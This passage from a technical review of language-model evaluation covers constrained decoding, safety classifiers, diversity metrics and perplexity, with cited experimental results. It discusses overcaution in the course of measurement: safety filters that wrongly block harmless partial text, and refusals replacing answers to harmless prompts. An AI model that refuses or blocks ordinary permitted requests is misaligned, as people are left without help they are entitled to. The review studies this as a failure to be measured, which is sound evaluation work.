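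Dang and colleagues propose better tokens, so they need fewer texts. One version masks any token after which the response can't finish within the token limit. Another also uses a hidden Markov model, a much simpler statistical model that they train to imitate the language model. They can easily compute c for this simpler model. In tests on function calls, keyword-based sentences and database queries, both versions converged with significantly fewer texts than plain masking. Both versions require a constraint that can be checked by a finite automaton, a machine that reads the text once and has a fixed number of internal states.

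Diffusion models need a further correction. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) gives a method that samples exactly, at every step, from the model's current predictions restricted to allowed texts. Thimmaiah and colleagues prove that the finished texts still aren't, in general, exact samples from the model's distribution restricted to allowed texts, because the model keeps only some of the sampled tokens at each step and then changes its predictions for the rest. Their decoder compensates by reweighting several texts, using quantities the step-by-step method has already computed.

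**Markov chain sampling.** The method of Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues, which starts from a masked response and revises it, accepts a change from w to w′ with probability

min(1, [P(w′) q(w | w′)] / [P(w) q(w′ | w)])

where q(w′ | w) is the probability of proposing w′ when the current text is w. Suppose each proposal rewrites the whole response. With the two openings above, the method always accepts a move from A to B and accepts the reverse only once in 99 times. After ten proposals the share of A has dropped from 50% to about 1%, as it should.

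On grammar tasks, ten steps reduced the KL divergence by a factor of 2.1 to 5.1 compared with masking, depending on how the method chose the point to rewrite from. Each step can take as much computation as generating a new response. ASAp also approaches the exact distribution, but it can take thousands of samples to get close. On the database test scripts, its first 100 samples were further from that distribution than those produced by masking.

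Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues also tested whether matching the model's distribution more closely produced useful variety. They used 100 generated files per method as starting points for fuzzing, which tests a program by running it on large numbers of automatically altered inputs. The best version of their method covered 33.70% of the code branches in the database program SQLite, compared with 28.26% for masking. But of the three versions, the one closest to the exact distribution had the lowest coverage. Matching the model's distribution helped overall, but it does not guarantee the variety that a task needs.

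When AdapTrack, a backtracking method by Li and colleagues, finds that "rank" is invalid after "matrix_", it recalculates the probability of having started with "matrix", which falls from 60.46% to 0.55%. It therefore keeps that opening with a probability of about 0.9% and otherwise returns to the start and chooses a different token. Compared with masking, AdapTrack improved the completion of real calls to a machine learning library by up to 38.93%, and results on two general coding benchmarks by up to 7.84% and 6.42%.

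Approximately aligned decoding applies a similar test after each error. It corrects earlier choices only then, so it still favours some openings too much and does not reproduce the exact distribution. It needs more model calls when errors are more frequent. It used 4.2 calls per token with banned vowels, but only 1.02 across a benchmark of practical Python tasks.

Özgü and colleagues' system, SHIM, estimates c in advance. For each grammar, it takes 1,000 unconstrained responses, records which are valid, and trains a small model to predict validity from the candidate token and information that the masking software's parser already tracks. During generation, SHIM multiplies the probability of each allowed token by this prediction. On 14 grammars for logical expressions, its output's KL divergence from the exact distribution was 4 to 5 times lower than masking's. The simpler of its two full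 versions took 2.5 seconds per response, compared with 3.0 for masking and 16.6 for ASAp. Fitting takes at most five minutes per grammar. The gains were less consistent for database queries, where plain masking remained best on one of the four tested.

*GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) makes the correction during training, so it loses the advantage of leaving the model unchanged. It rewards a model for allowed outputs to which the original model assigns high probability and from which the original can reconstruct the input. The trained models scored 9.8 points higher on average than the originals when both used greedy decoding with masking, with no extra computation during generation. Rewarding likelihood alone tended to favour generic outputs that had lost information from the input.

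### When a constraint fits the task

Some constraints improve results because they remove only mistakes. In *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026) tested this with TOML, a simple format for configuration files. Three models each wrote ten files for each of 100 specifications, and the score was the percentage of files that exactly matched a reference file.

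| Constraint | Gemma 2, 2B | Qwen 2.5, 32B | Qwen3-Coder-Next, 80B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3 | 40.3 | 62.5 |
| Complete TOML grammar | 48.1 | 41.3 | 62.5 |
| Same grammar without comments | 48.1 | 41.3 | 62.5 |
| Same grammar without the optional space before "=" | 28.6 | 39.7 | 1.9 |

The complete grammar helped the smallest model most, because about 40% of its unconstrained files had errors. It did nothing for the largest model, which already made almost no syntax errors. Forbidding comments was also harmless. But forbidding one optional space, which doesn't change a file's meaning, reduced the largest model's score by 97%, and most of its attempts ran out of time. The damage a rule does thus depends on how heavily the model relies on what the rule forbids, which may not be obvious from reading the rule.

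The same study compared ordinary generation with generation constrained by a published type checker for TypeScript, a programming language. The checker rejects some valid programs, including any that call a function before defining it. Six models attempted 159 programming problems, with ten runs at each of three temperatures. Programs generated without the checker passed the tests more often in all but two settings, where the difference was not significant. For Qwen 2.5 at low temperature, the pass rate was 82.3% without the checker and 72.3% with it.

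One problem was to count palindromic numbers. The model began a call to `isPalindrome`, a function it would have defined later, and the checker forced it to call `isNaN` instead. The program compiled but gave wrong answers. In other cases, the model repeated the same text until it reached the limit. But where both methods produced correct programs, the model assigned the constrained ones just as high a probability as the unconstrained ones. The harm was therefore concentrated in cases where the checker had steered the model away from its usual solution.

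Even a well-chosen constraint may help only if the decoder can undo its earlier choices. Melcer and colleagues used a detector for function and variable names that do not exist. On the tasks where the detector changed at least one output, a 15-billion-parameter model passed 21.4% of the tests without a constraint, 22.1% with masking, and 25.9% with approximately aligned decoding, which can backtrack.

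### From grammars to safety classifiers

The argument about c applies to any rule, so masking with a toxicity classifier also boosts responses whose openings rarely lead to text that passes the classifier. The size of this effect is limited by how often the mask intervenes. Masking is equivalent to sampling normally and redrawing any forbidden token, so a masked response can differ from an unconstrained one only if the unconstrained one would have contained a forbidden token. If a fraction r of unconstrained responses contain one, masking can change the average of any score between 0 and 1 by at most r.

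For a perfect grammar mask, r equals the unsafe mass ε. Grammar experiments often have r near one, as with the database test scripts, so they tend to show much more damage than a safety rule would cause on ordinary prompts. But r can far exceed ε when a classifier judges unfinished text. If the classifier wrongly blocks the next token 1% of the time, independently at each step, it will interfere with 63% of harmless 100-token responses.

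False alarms of this kind are hard to avoid. A parser can check whether a half-written program still has a valid ending, but almost any half-written sentence can still end harmlessly, so a safety filter has to classify fragments, and later words can make its classification wrong. Most repairs for hard constraints assume that this doesn't happen. Melcer and colleagues, for instance, require that no added text can turn an error into an acceptable response, but they note that this fails when a harmless word contains a profane one. The nearest parallel to an overcautious safety classifier is the TypeScript checker, which rejected 982 of 4,231 correctly compiling programs that the smallest model wrote without constraints.

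Rejection sampling checks only the finished response, so the check can be a classifier or a grammar. Markov chain sampling can also use either, if its proposals don't depend on evaluating partial responses. The methods that depend on a parser or a finite automaton have no direct equivalent for toxicity. Adapting them for safety would require a model trained to predict, from the text so far, whether the whole response will be acceptable.

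Kim and colleagues' experiments suggest caution about such predictions. They trained three classifiers to recognise drafts that would satisfy a pattern, and used them to guide PLAID in place of the exact calculation. The classifiers were reasonably accurate. In 74% to 81% of comparisons, they ranked a draft that would satisfy the pattern above one that would not. Guidance by the best classifier raised the average score it gave from 0.4 to 0.6, yet only 2.27% of the resulting texts satisfied the natural-language patterns, and none satisfied those for structured data. This failure could be detected because there is an exact test for whether a text satisfies a pattern. There is no such test for toxicity, so an evaluator has to rely on human raters or on a second classifier that also makes errors.

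## Measuring diversity and repetition

Entropy is difficult to estimate for long responses because even a large sample rarely contains the same text twice. Most evaluators therefore count repeated phrases within a response or compare responses with each other. They tend to call both measures "diversity", although a safety method can improve one and worsen the other.

### What the common scores record

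An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens. Distinct-n is the number of different n-grams in a text divided by the total number of n-grams, though some papers divide by the number of tokens instead. With n = 1, it is the type-token ratio. *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (Li, Galley and colleagues, 2015) introduced Distinct-n in work on chatbots that gave commonplace replies such as "I don't know" whatever the user wrote. Evaluators can detect this fault with Distinct-n only if they pool many replies before counting, since a single "I don't know" contains no repeated words.

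Many safety papers use a different score, the n-gram product:

D(y) = (u₂/t₂) × (u₃/t₃) × (u₄/t₄)

Here u₂ is the number of different 2-grams in the response y, t₂ is the total number of 2-grams, and the other terms are the same counts for 3-grams and 4-grams. Su, Lan and colleagues call this score "diversity" in *A Contrastive Framework for Neural Text Generation* (2022), but describe it as a measure of degeneration, the tendency of a model to fall into dull, repetitive text. Karnik and Bansal use the same formula in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (2025) to judge the diversity of their safety method's output. Ashrafi, Jauregi Unanue and Piccardi also define diversity by the repeated n-grams in one generated sequence in *Pref-CTRL* (2026). *Collab* (2025) takes a low repetition rate as a sign that a model can give novel, varied responses. *Adaptive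 Blockwise Search* (2025), which also tests a method for making output less harmful, instead computes Distinct-2 over a whole set of responses, so its "diversity" column is not comparable with the others.

| Score | Calculation | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Type-token ratio or Distinct-n, per response | Different n-grams ÷ all n-grams | Repetition within a response |
| N-gram product | Product of the unique fractions for n = 2, 3, 4 | Repetition within a response |
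| Distinct-n, pooled | Same ratio over many responses together | Both quantities, mixed |
| Compression ratio, pooled | Size of the joined responses ÷ size after compression | Both quantities, mixed |
| Self-BLEU | Average overlap in short word sequences between responses | Similarity across responses |
| Pairwise embedding distance | 1 − average cosine similarity over all pairs | Diversity across responses |

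An embedding is a list of numbers a model produces to represent a text's meaning, and texts with similar meanings should have a cosine similarity near 1. Compression is a simpler way to measure repetition. A program such as gzip stores a repeated phrase as a reference to its earlier occurrence, so repetitive text shrinks more. Gzip searches only the previous 32 kilobytes, or roughly 5,000 English words, so it misses copies that are further apart.

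Papers also define the compression ratio in opposite ways. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (Shaib, Barrow and colleagues, 2024) divides the original size by the compressed size, so a high ratio means repetitive text, although the paper twice describes the ratio the other way round. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) divides the compressed size by the original size, so a high ratio means varied text.

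### A loop and a refusal

Suppose a 100-token response consists of one ten-token phrase repeated ten times, and the ten tokens all differ. It contains ten different n-grams of each length, out of 99, 98 and 97 in total, so

D = (10/99) × (10/98) × (10/97) ≈ 0.001

The refusal "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" repeats no pair of words, so it scores 1 for diversity within a response. It still scores 1 if the model gives the same refusal to every prompt, even though there is then no diversity across responses.

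The table compares two imaginary systems that each answer 100 prompts. The looping system repeats a single phrase throughout each answer. It uses a different phrase for each prompt, and no two of its phrases share a pair of words.

| System | Average n-gram product | Pooled Distinct-2 | Different responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same refusal to every prompt | 1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| A different loop for every prompt | 0.001 | 0.10 | 100 |

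The refusing system scores far higher on the n-gram product, but the looping system scores ten times as high on pooled Distinct-2. Less extreme systems can show the same conflict. Suppose 100 different answers each score 0.90 on the n-gram product, and a filter replaces 20 of them with the same stock refusal. The average product rises to 0.92, while the number of different responses drops from 100 to 81.

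Scoring responses one at a time cannot detect a loss of diversity across responses. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026) points out that LLM judges and human raters who see single texts cannot detect mode collapse, in which a model keeps producing the same few outputs.

A decoder can match human writing on the n-gram product, a measure of "diversity", while producing only one continuation for each passage. Su and colleagues had versions of GPT-2 continue Wikipedia passages for 128 tokens. Greedy decoding with an ordinarily trained model scored 0.04 on the n-gram product, top-p sampling scored 0.94, and the human-written originals scored 0.95. The team's own decoder, contrastive search, also scored 0.95 with a model they had trained for it. Contrastive search always picks the candidate token with the best balance of high probability and low similarity to the earlier tokens. It involves no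 randomness, so it returns the same continuation every time it receives the same passage.

Human text scores 0.95 rather than 1 because good prose reuses some phrases, so 1 is not the target. If a constrained system scores 0.99 on texts of the same length, its output is not more varied than human writing in any useful sense.

*ARGS* (2024), which uses a reward model to guide token choice, reports a diversity of 0.670 for its greedy version and 0.772 for its sampling version. The greedy version can give only one response per prompt, so its score cannot measure variety across responses to the same prompt. The roughly 15% higher score for sampling therefore does not measure how much sampling increases that variety.

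### How length changes the scores

Longer texts score as less diverse on most of these measures, because writers keep reusing common words and introduce fewer new ones as a text goes on. Shaib and colleagues found that whole news articles, averaging 452 words, had a compression ratio of 2.62, compared with 2.37 for the articles' first three sentences. When they cut all texts to the length of the shortest one for each story, both ratios were 2.27.

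The same correction changed the ranking of the language models that summarised the articles. StableLM wrote the longest summaries and had the highest compression ratio, at 2.72 against 2.54 for Llama-2. After truncation, Llama-2's summaries were more repetitive, with a ratio of 2.96 against 2.39 for StableLM. Across all the models' texts, scores based on type-token ratios correlated strongly with length, while Self-BLEU correlated only weakly with it.

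Length affects the n-gram product too. The ten-token loop scores 0.001 after 100 tokens, but 0.17 if the system stops it after 20. A safety method that only ends responses sooner will therefore seem to reduce repetition. Very short texts can get a perfect score by definition, as in *RangeSWA* (2026), which assigns zero repetition to anything under four words.

Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, propose a correction called expectation-adjusted distinct, or EAD. It replaces the total number of tokens with the number of different tokens one would expect by chance:

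EAD = N / (V × [1 − (1 − 1/V)^C])

N is the number of different tokens, C is the total number of tokens, and V is the vocabulary size. The divisor assumes that all V tokens are equally likely. With V = 30,522, a generator that picked tokens this way would have an uncorrected ratio (N/C) of about 1.00 over 100 tokens, 0.85 over 10,000 and 0.29 over 100,000, even though its behaviour never changed. Its EAD would stay at about 1 at all three lengths.

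EAD does little to correct the score of a single response. For a response of 500 tokens, the divisor is 496 instead of 500, which changes the score by less than 1%. Real prose repeats words like "the" and "of" long before it reaches 500 tokens, and the correction is too small to account for this. EAD suits large pooled samples, but evaluators need another way to compare individual responses of different lengths.

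Liu and colleagues compared the measure with crowdworkers' ratings of the variety in groups of 15 replies from ten dialogue systems. On everyday conversations, the rank correlation with these ratings was 0.62 for EAD and 0.42 for the original ratio. On film subtitles, the figures were 0.65 and 0.62. Ten systems is a small sample, and each system's replies averaged between 8 and 12 tokens, so the experiment hardly tested the correction on texts of very different lengths. Liu and colleagues also found that EAD still fell with length on Twitter data.

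Truncating texts to a common length is more reliable but discards information. Loops often develop late in a response, where truncation would remove them, and adding a system with shorter texts means recalculating every score. Truncation works especially badly with refusals, because cutting all responses to the length of an eight-word refusal would leave little to measure. A moving-average type-token ratio avoids some of these problems by calculating the ratio in every window of, say, 50 words and averaging the results, but it misses repeats that are further apart than the window length.

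Pooled Distinct-2 depends on the number of responses as well as their length. Ten copies of the same refusal have a pooled Distinct-2 of 0.1, and 100 copies have 0.01. If a safety filter discards some responses and the evaluator pools the rest, the smaller sample will look more diverse. Pairwise scores avoid this problem because their expected value does not depend on the number of responses.

### Wording and meaning

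Two responses can share no phrases and still express the same idea. Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, tested which diversity scores can distinguish varied content from varied wording. They asked crowdworkers to write five replies to the same prompt that differed as much as possible in content, then to choose one of those replies and rephrase it five times. One set of rephrasings, answering a question about what someone had missed in the first 20 minutes, included "Not much" and "It was pretty dull". For each of three tasks, the researchers collected 100 sets of each kind and measured how accurately each score separated them, where 50% is chance.

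| Score | Story endings | Replies to comments | Completing a three-word opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-n | 77% | 67% | 68% |
| Sentence-BERT embedding distance | 90% | 79% | 81% |
| Human ratings of the whole set | 95% | 81% | 89% |

Distinct-n was the weakest of the three on every task, and embeddings came close to human raters on one of them. Tevet and Berant then used language models to generate sets of ten responses at temperatures from 0.2 to 1.2. The order reversed, and Distinct-n followed the temperature most closely, with rank correlations of 0.76 to 0.91, compared with 0.69 to 0.81 for human ratings. Since Distinct-n mainly measures wording and people respond more to content, Tevet and Berant concluded that temperature mostly changes the form of a text. This inference is indirect, and the models were GPT-2 and another model from the same period.

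Raising the temperature plausibly changes a text's words more easily than its ideas. Temperature rescales the odds at every token, and near-synonyms often have similar probabilities, so a small increase is enough to swap them. A different idea may depend on an opening that the model rarely chooses. A safety mask may have a similar effect, because when it blocks a word, the most likely substitute often continues the same thought. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) describes gains in lexical diversity (variety of words) as "relatively easy to achieve".

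*Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (Li, Zenn and colleagues, 2026) suggests that such variety can matter little. It compared ordinary sampling with a method that works through the most likely alternative responses one by one and never generates the same one twice. Both methods ignored tokens below a probability cutoff. With a cutoff below 0.3, sampling produced text with a much larger share of unique 10-grams, but not better answers. At a cutoff of 0.05, a small Qwen model that took a majority vote over eight attempts solved 40.9% of school maths problems with sampling and 44.1% with the systematic method. When it had eight attempts at each programming task, it solved 47.6% with sampling and 52.4% with the systematic method.

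Their systematic method also abandons a new branch once it repeats ten tokens in a row from an earlier one. When the researchers let the abandoned branches continue, 86% to 88% reached the same final answer as the earlier branch, although only 17% to 20% matched its text word for word. These rates do not apply to all alternative responses, because the rule picks out branches that already look redundant. The method's accuracy advantage over sampling also depended on the model. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, sampling did slightly better on the maths problems after eight attempts, at 89.9% against 88.9%. Unlike a maths problem, a poem has no single right answer, and a reader may value varied wording in it for its own sake.

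Embeddings come closer to capturing meaning, but researchers could pick an embedding model that gives the results they want. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) notes that there are millions to choose from and commits to a set of measures before looking at the results. Some similarity models barely distinguish between sources of text. When Shaib and colleagues applied BERTScore, which compares the embeddings of individual words, to news summaries, its average similarity stayed between 0.67 and 0.70 for all nine sources, human and machine. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), cosine distance matched human rankings of three methods less closely than the paper's own diversity measure did.

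### Counting only acceptable responses

Random tokens would beat any writer on Distinct-n and would be useless. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, therefore count only variety among responses that pass a quality test. Their basic measure of effective semantic diversity is

number of different meanings among acceptable responses / K

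where K is the number of responses generated, including the unacceptable ones. They applied it to 108 open-ended programming tasks, with 32 programs per task. A program was acceptable if it ran without errors and returned a result on every test input, and two programs had the same meaning if all their results matched. For 100 creative writing prompts, an LLM judge scored both the quality of the stories and their similarity.

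Shypula and colleagues compared base models, which are trained only to predict text, with versions also trained on human preferences. The preference-trained models were less diverse on measures of semantic difference that ignored quality, by 2.3 standard deviations for programs and 4.6 for stories. But they were more diverse on effective semantic diversity, which includes a quality test, by 1.3 standard deviations for programs and 1.5 for stories.

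Much of that gain came from producing more acceptable responses. Among valid programs alone, those from a preference-trained model generally duplicated one another's meaning more often than those from a model trained only on example answers. A safety constraint can have the same effect. Suppose that 16 of 32 unconstrained responses are acceptable and contain 12 different ideas, and that all 32 constrained responses are acceptable and contain 14. Effective diversity rises from 0.38 to 0.44, but 16 of the constrained responses may well contain fewer ideas than the 16 acceptable unconstrained ones. Evaluators should therefore report the share of acceptable responses separately and also compare equal numbers of acceptable responses.

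Shypula and colleagues also define a pairwise version that is less sensitive to the number of acceptable responses, but its formula for programs has an odd property. It gives a pair the maximum distance of 1 if one program is valid and the other is not. A set of 16 identical valid programs and 16 broken ones contains 256 such pairs out of 496, so it scores 0.52, while the basic measure gives it 1/32, or 0.03. Their version for stories avoids this by multiplying each pair's difference by both quality scores:

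d(a, b) = V(a) × V(b) × [1 − Sim(a, b)]

V is quality and Sim is similarity, both on a scale from 0 to 1. If either story is worthless, the pair adds nothing.

Human raters tend to consider quality when rating diversity, even when they aren't asked to. In Tevet and Berant's pilot experiments, people gave low diversity ratings to sets that were varied but badly written. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* reports a likely case of this. One method's stories averaged 1.8 out of 5 for quality, and relative to the other methods, people rated their diversity lower than the automatic measure did. To reduce the effect, Tevet and Berant had raters first judge the quality of one response, then told them to ignore quality when judging the set's diversity. They also found that rating a whole set worked better than rating every pair, at about a third of the cost, and that people struggled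 with sets of more than ten responses.

### Which measures to report

No single score covers all of this. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) combines 11 measures of diversity with 2 of quality, but a smaller set is easier to interpret if each measure captures something different. Shaib and colleagues recommend the compression ratio, Self-BLEU and the repetition of long n-grams across responses, because these correlate only weakly or moderately with each other. All three measure variation in wording, so an evaluation of safety methods also needs a measure of variation in meaning. The following are reasonable minimums.

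| Output | Across responses | Within a response | Sample | Length matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended writing | Embedding distance and Self-BLEU for each prompt; different ideas among acceptable texts | N-gram product, reported as repetition | 100 prompts, 32 responses each | Same token limit; compare equal-length openings |
| Chat answers | Embedding distance, only for prompts with several good answers | N-gram product and the share of responses that loop | 500 prompts, with 10 responses each for the open-ended ones | Compare responses of similar length |
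| Refusals | Refusal rate; number of different refusals | None needed | 500 harmless and 500 harmful prompts | Separate refusals before matching the rest |

For open-ended writing, the evaluator should calculate diversity for each prompt and then average over prompts, because pooling all the responses would also count the variety of the prompts. Shypula and colleagues used 32 responses per prompt. If a model gives some answer 5% of the time, 32 responses have an 81% chance of including it, compared with 40% for ten responses. Human ratings are worth adding where the budget allows. Tevet and Berant's results became stable at about 200 sets with ten ratings each.

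Many chat questions have one correct answer, so low diversity across responses to them is not a fault. Diversity across responses is informative only for requests with many good answers, such as gift ideas or opening lines, and the evaluator should select these prompts before seeing any output. Repetition within a response matters for every prompt. Average repetition can hide a few complete failures among many clean responses, so the evaluator should also report the share of responses that loop. A simple rule would be to count a response as looping if it is longer than 50 tokens and its n-gram product is below 0.1.

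Refusals distort every other score. They are short, so they raise the average n-gram product, and they resemble each other, so they lower across-response diversity. Evaluators should report both kinds of score with and without refusals. Refusals need not vary, since a service may want one clear, standard wording for harmful requests. The important measure for variety is how often that wording replaces an answer to a harmless prompt. With 500 harmless prompts and a refusal rate of 5%, the margin of error on that rate is about ±2 percentage points.

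## Measuring fluency, coherence and quality

Varied text can still be badly written, off topic or wrong, so evaluators also need to measure quality. The most common automatic score is perplexity, which is computed with a second language model. It can make a safety method look better or worse than it is, and the alternatives also have faults.

### What perplexity records

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a scoring model S:

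PPL(y) = exp(−(1/n) Σ ln S(y_i | x, y_1 … y_{i−1}))

Here y is a response of n tokens and x is the prompt, which some evaluators leave out. If S gives every token a probability of 1/10, the perplexity is 10. Evaluators treat low perplexity as a sign of fluency because they assume that a good language model assigns high probability to good writing.

*Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality* (2022) tests this assumption on text known to be good. Wang, Deng and colleagues used GPT-2 Large to score 2,786 passages from carefully edited Wikipedia articles, then spoiled the passages by repeating their endings.

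| Change to each passage | Average perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 412 |
| Last token repeated once | 235 |
| Last 5 tokens repeated 3 times | 21.9 |
| Last 10 tokens repeated 12 times | 4.8 |

Repeating the last ten tokens three or more times never made a passage score worse than its original. After a phrase has appeared several times in a row, a model assigns a high probability to its appearing again, so each repeat adds almost no surprisal and lowers the average.

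Good text can also score badly, especially if it is short. Most passages under 25 tokens had a perplexity between 100 and 1,000. One sentence about the emperor Nero scored 77 and the next scored 188, but the two together scored 61, because the first gave the scoring model context for the second. In another test, removing only the final punctuation mark raised the average perplexity from 169 to 280.

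A single unusual word raises perplexity more in a short text than in a long one. Suppose a scoring model gives one rare name a probability of 0.0001 and every other token a probability of 0.2. Without the name, the perplexity would be 5. The name raises it to 10.7 in a 10-token reply, but only to 5.4 in a 100-token reply.

Perplexity averages over all the tokens in a text, so it can hide an important error in a long one. If one word in a 200-token answer has a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.5, perplexity rises by only 3%, even if that word reverses a medical instruction. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result about copying strings of zeros and ones. If a standard transformer can copy a string of any length with near certainty, then for long enough strings there is another string, differing by one digit, that it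 copies wrongly. Yet the model's perplexity on the correct copy of that second string approaches 1, the perfect score. The paper reports the same trend in Gemma 3 4B when the last digit of a long run of zeros is changed.

Veličković and colleagues also show that perplexity can favour the less accurate of two models. If a model answers yes/no questions with accuracy a, and always gives its chosen answer a probability of c, then

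ln PPL = −a ln c − (1 − a) ln(1 − c)

A model with 90% accuracy and c = 0.9 scores 0.33. A model with 95% accuracy and c = 0.999 scores 0.35, which is worse, because each confident mistake adds so much to the score. This example compares models that predict known answers. An evaluator of safety methods compares texts using a fixed scoring model, so only the point about averaging applies directly.

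Lower perplexity alone does not show that writing has improved. In *Limits of n-gram Style Control for LLMs via Logit-Space Injection*, Ahmed (2026) adjusted a small model's logits towards the word sequences of *Don Quixote*. At a weak setting, perplexity under the unmodified model fell from 43.4 to 21.1, which Ahmed counts as a gain in fluency. But Ahmed generated only one greedy response to each of 20 prompts and did not measure repetition within responses. The prose may have improved, or it may have become simpler or more repetitive. At the strongest settings, perplexity exceeded 2,400 and the text often became incoherent, so an extreme rise is still a useful sign of degraded text.

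*Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024) reports that the perplexity of steered text did not match a separate measure of coherence. It suggests repetition as the reason and treats the perplexity results as having little meaning. *RangeSWA* still uses perplexity but, as a safeguard for one family of models, flags any result with word entropy below 5 and excludes it when choosing the best result.

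### When civil text is surprising

After an abusive prompt, a scoring model may assign a higher probability to more abuse than to a polite continuation, so the polite text can have a high perplexity even if it is well written. Kwak, Kim and Hwang (2022), in *Language Detoxification with Attribute-Discriminative Latent Space*, call some increase in perplexity "somewhat inevitable". Their method, ADLM, had a perplexity of 160 on toxic prompts, compared with 96 for DExperts, which combines an expert and an anti-expert model. Yet 45 people recruited online rated ADLM's text as more fluent and grammatical, and their ratings of the two methods' coherence did not differ significantly. Kwak and colleagues also acknowledge that ADLM sometimes avoids toxicity by producing incoherent text, so some of the increase reflects a loss of quality.

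Scoring continuations of toxic and non-toxic prompts separately is one way to distinguish the two causes. If perplexity is higher because the scoring model finds civil continuations of toxic prompts improbable, most of the increase should disappear with non-toxic prompts. *DESTEIN* (2024), which introduces a steering method of the same name, reports perplexity for 5,000 prompts of each kind. The table adds the ratio of each score to that of unconstrained GPT-2 Large.

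| Method | Toxic prompts | Ratio to GPT-2 | Non-toxic prompts | Ratio to GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 29.6 | 1 | 24.9 | 1 |
| GeDi | 63.7 | 2.15 | 25.5 | 1.02 |
| DExperts | 81.9 | 2.77 | 67.0 | 2.69 |
| DESTEIN | 41.0 | 1.39 | 34.6 | 1.39 |

GeDi, which reweights tokens with a smaller model trained on labelled comments, fits the civility explanation. DExperts and DESTEIN do not, because they raise perplexity by nearly the same factor after toxic and harmless prompts. *DESTEIN* attributes its increase to making the same edit whether or not the prompt is toxic, and suggests adding a classifier to decide when to intervene. GeDi's result is also hard to interpret, because it used a larger version of GPT-2 and reduced toxicity much less than DExperts did after harmless prompts. Its perplexity after those prompts may be low partly because it changed little.

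The effect of civility alone also has a limit that one can calculate. Suppose the original model does the scoring and gives safe continuations a total probability of 1 − ε. Under exact conditioning, the choice of a safe continuation adds −ln(1 − ε) to the total surprise, and perplexity spreads this over n tokens. The choice therefore multiplies perplexity by

(1 − ε)^(−1/n)

For a 20-token continuation, the factor is 1.12 if 90% of the model's continuations are unsafe. It reaches 2 only if about one continuation in a million is safe. Safe text is seldom that rare, and for 16% of the toxic prompts in the *DESTEIN* tests, GPT-2 produced no toxic text in 25 attempts. An increase beyond this factor means that the safe text is also less predictable in other ways, either because it is more varied than the toxic text or because the method has damaged it.

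Length can bias perplexity comparisons in favour of the safety method. *Contrastive Perplexity for Controlled Generation* (2024) observes that its detoxified text tends to be longer, and longer texts usually have lower perplexity. Blandness may have the same effect. In results collected by *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025), one classifier-guided decoder halved GPT-2's perplexity but reduced Distinct-2 from 0.87 to 0.78.

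### How cheap scores compare with judged fluency

In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) compared perplexity and other scores that take little compute with ratings by an LLM judge. They tested three sizes of Qwen3 and one of SmolLM3, each as a base model and as a version trained to follow instructions. They tried to change the output of these eight models with prompting, fine-tuning on example texts, and three kinds of activation steering, which edits hidden states during generation.

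The first task was to include one of 60 concepts, such as "carrot" or "swimming", in responses to 100 generic prompts, such as "Describe a place." For each combination of concept, method and model, the researchers generated 1,000 responses of up to 100 tokens. The second task was to avoid toxic text after prompts designed to provoke it. A 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, acting as the judge, scored responses 0, 1 or 2 for fluency, for following the prompt, and for success at the task.

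To check the judge, the researchers themselves rated 1,200 responses from the first task and 200 from the second, without knowing which method had produced them. The table shows how closely their ratings agreed with the judge's. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. This version counts a two-point difference as twice as bad as a one-point difference.

| Rating | Kappa | Same score | One point apart | Two points apart |
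|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept present | 0.78 | 992 | 141 | 55 |
| Fluency | 0.62 | 1,004 | 169 | 15 |
| Following the prompt | 0.46 | 817 | 326 | 45 |
| Absence of toxicity | 0.86 | 172 | 28 | 0 |

The researchers' average agreement on 30 responses that they all rated was 0.82. The judge matched human scores more often for fluency than for the concept, but kappa was lower for fluency because those ratings varied less, which made agreement by chance more likely. Over half of the one-point differences between the judge and the human raters on following the prompt occurred because models asked to "Explain a belief" often defined the word "belief", which the judge accepted as a full answer and the human raters did not.

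When steering succeeded in adding a concept to a base model's text, the text became much less fluent, often because the model repeated the concept. One model wrote "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot" over and over. The instruction-trained models stayed fluent but mostly ignored the steering. Prompting and fine-tuning worked better than steering for adding concepts, but steering worked better for reducing toxicity.

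Macocco and colleagues then averaged each score for all 48 combinations of model and method, counting no intervention as a method, and compared the rankings. Perplexity had a rank correlation of 0 with judged fluency, while type-token ratio, the number of different words in a response divided by its total number of words, had a correlation of 0.81. Some of their examples show why. The ratios in the last column come from counting the words in each full text.

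| Text | Perplexity | Type-token ratio |
|---|---|---|
| "Carrots are carrot, carrots are carrot …" | 4.3 | 0.17 |
| "The main part of the plant is the root …" | 5.2 | 0.58 |
| "Once, in a land of eternal twilight, a young rabbit …" | 17.5 | 0.90 |
| "What is the sound of the carrot?" | 50.3 | 0.86 |

The loop has the lowest perplexity, and a short, grammatical question has the highest. Fine-tuned models also tended to score badly because their writing was more ornate, as in "Softly rustling fabric, like the whisper of a sock sliding across a drawer".

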